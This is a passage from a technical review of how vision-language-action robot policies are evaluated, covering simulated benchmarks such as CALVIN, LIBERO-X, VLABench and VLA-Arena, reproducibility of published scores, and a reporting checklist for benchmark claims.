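*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers published between 2023 and May 2026, found that researchers often treat simulated scores as evidence of ability on a physical robot. More than 70% of the papers that include simulated tests use LIBERO, SimplerEnv or CALVIN. Only 16.7% of the papers surveyed give confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, and many papers with physical trials report just 10 to 20 per task.

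The survey sets four conditions for using a benchmark score as evidence of progress. The benchmark must distinguish between the best models, its metrics must capture the claimed ability, its procedure must make results comparable between papers, and there must be good reason to think its results carry over to the real setting. The survey concludes that current practice fails all four. On the last, it states that scores on standard test suites correlate only weakly with physical performance unless the suites have been calibrated to the physical set-up.

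The experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this directly for LIBERO. For CALVIN, it is a reasonable inference because the two tests are similar, but comparing the same policies in CALVIN and on a matching physical desk would give much stronger evidence. The comparison would also have to use the robot, camera positions and tasks of interest, since a simulator that predicts well for one set-up may predict poorly for another.

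Physical trials don't always settle the matter either, because laboratories use different robots, objects and definitions of success. A rate of 80% in one paper may be less impressive than 60% in another. The survey recommends reading most of these results as demonstrations that a policy can work, not as proof that it is better than other policies. It also recommends that researchers state whether they are using a simulator to measure competence within the test, to measure robustness, or to stand in for a physical robot. An ATC of 4.8 measures competence within the test.

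## Which newer benchmarks repair which weaknesses?

Newer simulated benchmarks vary their scenes far more than CALVIN and LIBERO do, require more language understanding, and make it easier to find out why a policy failed. No single benchmark does all of this, and some introduce new problems, but they reveal weaknesses that scores on the older ones don't show. For example, π0.5 succeeds in about 98% of LIBERO episodes but only 18% of episodes at the hardest level of LIBERO-X, a newer benchmark.

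### More varied scenes and objects

CALVIN has three blocks on one kind of desk. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks for two-armed robots, built with a library of 731 objects in 147 categories. The clutter, background, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction can all change between episodes.

In RoboTwin, a language model writes the program that demonstrates each task. The simulator runs the program ten times while a second model watches for mistakes, and the first model uses this feedback to revise the program, up to five times. This process produced more than 100,000 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues report that adding such data to ten physical demonstrations more than quadrupled a policy's success rate. This shows that the data are useful for training, but it doesn't show that RoboTwin scores predict scores on physical robots.

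The best score with random variations had already reached 96.1% by the time of Jiang and colleagues' June 2026 audit. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues left out clutter that resembles the target in appearance or meaning, to avoid confusing the policy. For example, a robot told to move a can doesn't have to choose between two similar cans.

*RoboCasa* (2024) varies whole kitchens. It has 100 tasks, 120 kitchen scenes and more than 2,500 objects, some of them made with generative AI. *RoboCasa365* (2026) expands this to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens. This variety takes a lot of demonstration data, and the new version comes with over 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours of generated ones.

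*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports success rates of 74.5% on RoboCasa and 57.4% on RoboCasa365. The hardest part of RoboCasa365 requires combinations of tasks that were not in the training data. The paper describes both results as state of the art, but the audit had listed a RoboCasa score of 79.2% a month earlier. The two RoboCasa scores may come from different training data or settings.

### Raising the difficulty in steps

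Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, add one type of difficulty at each of five levels and keep all the earlier ones. They trained five policies on new demonstrations and got these success rates, in per cent:

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | Average of five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small changes in object positions | 65.2 | 39.4 |
| 2 | Larger changes in position | 53.2 | 29.6 |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 36.0 | 17.0 |
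| 4 | New colours, textures and objects, including look-alikes | 24.1 | 11.5 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 | 8.2 |

Wang and colleagues call the 3.3-point drop at Level 5 modest, but few successes remained before that level, and rewording the instructions removed 28% of them. That is slightly more than the 25% that the larger position changes removed at Level 2. Each level also keeps the changes from earlier levels, so the results don't show how much rewording would lower success in a familiar scene.

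Unfamiliar objects are especially difficult. At Level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of episodes that included look-alikes but in only 7.2% of those with objects it had never seen.

Level 1 scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so something other than weak generalisation must explain the low scores there. LIBERO-X has only about four demonstrations per task (2,520 for 600 tasks), compared with 50 in LIBERO, and it limits a policy to 1.1 times the average human completion time. The scarce data and tight time limit may account for some of the failures. The decline from one level to the next is therefore better evidence of weak generalisation than the Level 1 score.

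Wang and colleagues argue that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at Level 1 after training on their data, but 0.9% after training on more than 20,000 demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus. However, Wang and colleagues made the test scenes by altering their own training scenes, so the higher score could be due to training in similar scenes as well as to more varied demonstrations.

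### Checking that the new positions are possible

The CALVIN audit could not rule out that its new block positions were simply harder. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing a second policy in the same positions.

One study moved the target objects in LIBERO's Object suite by 4 to 12 cm. The official test never moves the target in six of the suite's ten tasks. The study kept only the 27 of 50 task and position combinations in which a separate policy, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time.

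| Success, % | Usual positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 89.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 22.1 |

Another policy could do the tasks in these positions, so X-VLA's failures there mostly reflect its own limitations. Ide and colleagues also repeated the selection with other policies in place of VLA-JEPA, and the main differences remained.

Further training can make this problem worse without changing the official score. On one task, extra training left π0.5's success rate at 100% in the usual positions but reduced it from 93.3% to 34.7% in other positions.

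*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) instead varies the robot's hardware set-up. Average success across eight policies fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest of its five levels and to 50.9% at the most severe.

These tests expose weaknesses better than they predict real-world rankings. When Ide and colleagues applied their method to SimplerEnv, scores in new positions matched physical-robot rankings no better than the standard scores did.

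### Instructions that state a need

CALVIN's instructions state the action, such as opening the drawer. *VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes some instructions that only imply the action. In one task, a person says they are thirsty after the gym and would like an ice-cold soda, and the robot must infer that it should fetch a cola from the fridge. Another task asks for the national flower of the Netherlands, which requires knowing that this is the tulip.

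VLABench has 100 task categories and 2,164 objects. Its comparison table lists ALFRED as lacking rich, non-template language, which is unfair because people wrote all of ALFRED's instructions. VLABench also tests whether a model can infer an unstated need, which is a real addition because ALFRED's goals name the task openly.

The benchmark's common-sense and indirect-instruction tracks start from familiar episodes and change the wording. A policy's loss on them is therefore easier to attribute to language than a loss on a completely new task. Recent success rates in *UNITAS* (2026) show how policies do under three of the conditions:

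| Success, % | Familiar conditions | New object categories | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 47.0 | 21.2 | 29.1 |
| X-VLA | 40.0 | 11.0 | 33.0 |
| π0.5 | 65.4 | 38.2 | 43.9 |
| UNITAS | 75.1 | 28.9 | 53.8 |

A single average would hide how the models' results differ across conditions. UNITAS does best in familiar conditions but worse than π0.5 with new object categories. Indirect instructions reduced π0's success rate from 47.0% to 17.3%, but X-VLA's only from 40.0% to 39.0%.

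VLABench also reports an intention score, which shows whether a policy that failed was heading for the right object. It usually gives credit if the gripper came within 15 cm of the target. On a crowded table, a gripper could come that close while reaching for something else, so the score is only rough evidence that the policy understood the instruction.

Researchers test only a small part of VLABench. The evaluation in *When to Switch* (2026) covers ten tasks, each with 500 scripted demonstrations. The original Track 6 tested long tasks, such as turning over playing cards and choosing the best poker hand. π0 succeeded in 2.0% of the episodes. In *UNITAS* and *EnactOpt* (2026), Track 6 tests unfamiliar textures instead. A high average score in a recent paper is therefore not evidence that a policy can plan VLABench's long tasks.

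The wording is also partly artificial, because GPT-4o generated the more conversational instructions. A policy might learn GPT-4o's way of hinting at a request but still struggle with how people actually speak. *EnactOpt* adds that the common-sense and indirect-instruction tracks can require overlapping reasoning, so they do not measure two fully separate abilities.

### Telling causes of failure apart

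A policy may fail because it misunderstood a word or because it couldn't see the object clearly. The *VLA-Arena* benchmark (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies language, vision and the task separately.

The language level, from W0 to W4, is the number of words replaced with related ones from a dictionary database. At W4, an instruction to pick up an apple and put it on a bowl becomes "Select the eating apple and set it on the vessel". For vision, V1 changes the lighting, V2 adds new object colours, V3 moves the camera and V4 adds image noise.

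A researcher can apply W4, which changes the words, separately from V4, which changes the images. However, the visual changes are cumulative, so a failure at V3 might come from the camera position or from its combination with the new colours. The word substitutions can also change an instruction's meaning. "Apple" may become "edible fruit", which no longer identifies the target if there is also a pear on the table.

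The 170 tasks have three further levels of difficulty, L0 to L2. Policies train only on L0, and the other levels test whether their skills extend to harder versions. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 generally did best of six policies, but its success rates fell steeply:

| π0, success in % | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distracting objects | 92 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving distracting objects | 78 | 70 | 18 |
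| New combinations of objects and spatial relations | 76 | 10 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 80 | 52 | 4 |
| Several skills in sequence | 92 | 2 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stationary distractors cause more trouble than moving ones. But the stationary distractors at L1 look similar to the target, while the moving test has only one distractor at that level, so similarity may matter more than movement. RoboTwin 2.0 excludes distractors that look similar to the target.

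They also suggest that policies tolerate reworded instructions because the policies pay little attention to language. Their results partly contradict this, since a missing or incorrect instruction reduced success by 52% to 64% on L0 tasks, compared with 28% on LIBERO, so the policy was using the instruction. It may have tolerated rewording because it recognised enough of the unchanged words to identify the task.

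VLA-Arena also measures safety by adding a cost for every step in which the robot violates a constraint. A low cost does not necessarily mean the robot acted safely. On the hardest version of grasping dangerous tools, π0 had a cost of only 0.5, but it never completed the task. According to *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the official figure can also include cost that was present before the robot moved.

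The harder levels are useful only if researchers report results on them and follow the training rule. *LoopVLA* (2026) trains and tests only at L0. When Zhang and colleagues added L1 demonstrations to π0's training, its success around stationary obstacles rose from 36% to 90% at L1 but only from 38% to 40% at L2. A high L1 score may therefore come from training at that level.

LIBERO-Plus is designed to isolate individual causes of failure, but it can accidentally change the instructions as well. Ide and colleagues found that it adds technical settings to the instructions in 84.7% of its test cases. For example, an instruction to put soup in a basket might be followed by words and numbers describing the camera position. Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA, a small policy, by 18 to 52 percentage points, depending on the suite. The success rates of the other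 eight policies changed by at most 8.2 points.

Those eight include π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the stray text is unlikely to explain most of their large losses when LIBERO-Plus moved the camera. For SmolVLA, though, the stray text could have caused most of a drop that appeared to come from visual changes.

### Running every test the same way

Each benchmark needs its own simulator and software versions, so connecting six models to 14 benchmarks separately could take 84 integrations. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 20 by having developers connect each model and each benchmark once to a shared interface. The software can also run many copies of a simulator at once, which cuts a full LIBERO test from about 14 hours to 18 minutes.

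Choi and colleagues reran published models on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. Most scores were close to the published ones, and these had the largest gaps on each benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | SimplerEnv | 67.7% | 59.7% |
| DB-CogACT | SimplerEnv | 69.5% | 63.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | LIBERO | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| X-VLA | CALVIN, ABC→D | 4.43 | 4.30 |

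They conclude that the published scores largely reproduce. That conclusion is reasonable for LIBERO and CALVIN but less convincing for SimplerEnv, where two of the three models scored at least six points below their published results. Chance may explain part of DB-CogACT's gap, since the test has only 24 starting arrangements for each of four tasks.

X-VLA has three CALVIN scores: 4.43 as published, 4.30 in vla-eval and 4.17 in the audit. Someone introducing a new policy could report a lead 0.26 larger just by comparing it with the lowest score instead of the published one.

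Small mistakes in connecting a model to a benchmark can greatly lower its score. Taking the robot's position readings from the wrong source cut X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. Converting rotations differently cut OpenVLA-OFT's score on the long tasks from 95% to 56%. A low score on a rerun may therefore reflect such a mistake.

A shared interface also leaves some choices open, such as how many predicted actions a policy carries out before its next observation. When Ide and colleagues reduced this number from 50 to 10 for π0.5, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% on LIBERO's Object suite and from 40.2% to 89.5% in the new positions. But X-VLA on SimplerEnv's WidowX arm scored 0% with five actions and 94% with 30, so no single setting is fair to every policy.

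Choi and colleagues also collected published results for more than 500 models and found that 81% had results on only one of the 17 benchmarks they tracked. Easier testing could lead researchers to test models on more benchmarks, but Choi and colleagues have reproduced published scores in vla-eval only for LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. VLABench, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa also run in vla-eval, but without that check. vla-eval measures only task success, so it cannot yet report partial progress or unsafe behaviour.

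Results from several benchmarks are not necessarily independent evidence either. LIBERO, LIBERO-X, RoboCasa and VLABench all use the MuJoCo physics engine, so a policy could do well on all four partly because it had adapted to how MuJoCo models contact and friction.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose a policy reaches an ATC of 4.6 on ABC→D. If it were equally likely to succeed at every task, it would complete about 97% of the tasks it attempts and 87% of the five-task chains. Over 1,000 chains, the sampling error in the ATC would be about ±0.07.

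To make the score interpretable, the paper should first report how the researchers obtained it. Ide and colleagues propose a reporting card that, adapted to CALVIN, would include:

- the number of chains, their starting states and the time limit for each instruction
- the exact text the policy received
- the cameras and other inputs, the format of its actions, and how many it carried out before looking again
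- how the researchers chose which version of the policy to test
- the outcome of every chain

These details would support the claim that the policy is good at CALVIN's official test. Broader conclusions need further results:

| Conclusion | What else the paper should report | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy understands language | ATC with several people's wordings, and where the arm goes when the instruction names a different object | New wording sharply lowers the score, or the arm goes to a remembered place |
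| It has general manipulation skill | Success on each of the 34 tasks, ATC with new block positions and imperfect images, and results with more varied objects | The policy fails at particular tasks or outside the usual conditions |
| It is ready for deployment | Trials of the same trained policy on the intended robot, with success rates, damage, decision time and human interventions | The robot is unreliable, unsafe or too slow in its intended setting |

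To test language understanding, the researchers should also train the policy with task numbers in place of sentences. If it still reached 4.6, the score would provide no evidence that the policy understands language beyond telling the tasks apart. They could also test the original policy without instructions. Its ATC should fall below about 0.4, and a much higher score would suggest that the policy could identify the task from something else.

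To assess skill, a paper should report the original score separately from the losses under changed conditions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* does this by reporting normal success, the drop under physical and visual changes, and the drop under rewording. If a hypothetical policy's score fell from 4.6 to 3.5 when the blocks moved, reporting only the average of 4.05 would hide the drop.

To support a claim about deployment, the paper would need more than the usual 10 to 20 physical trials per task. It should also report who decided when each task was finished, since CALVIN's simulator detects completion for the policy.
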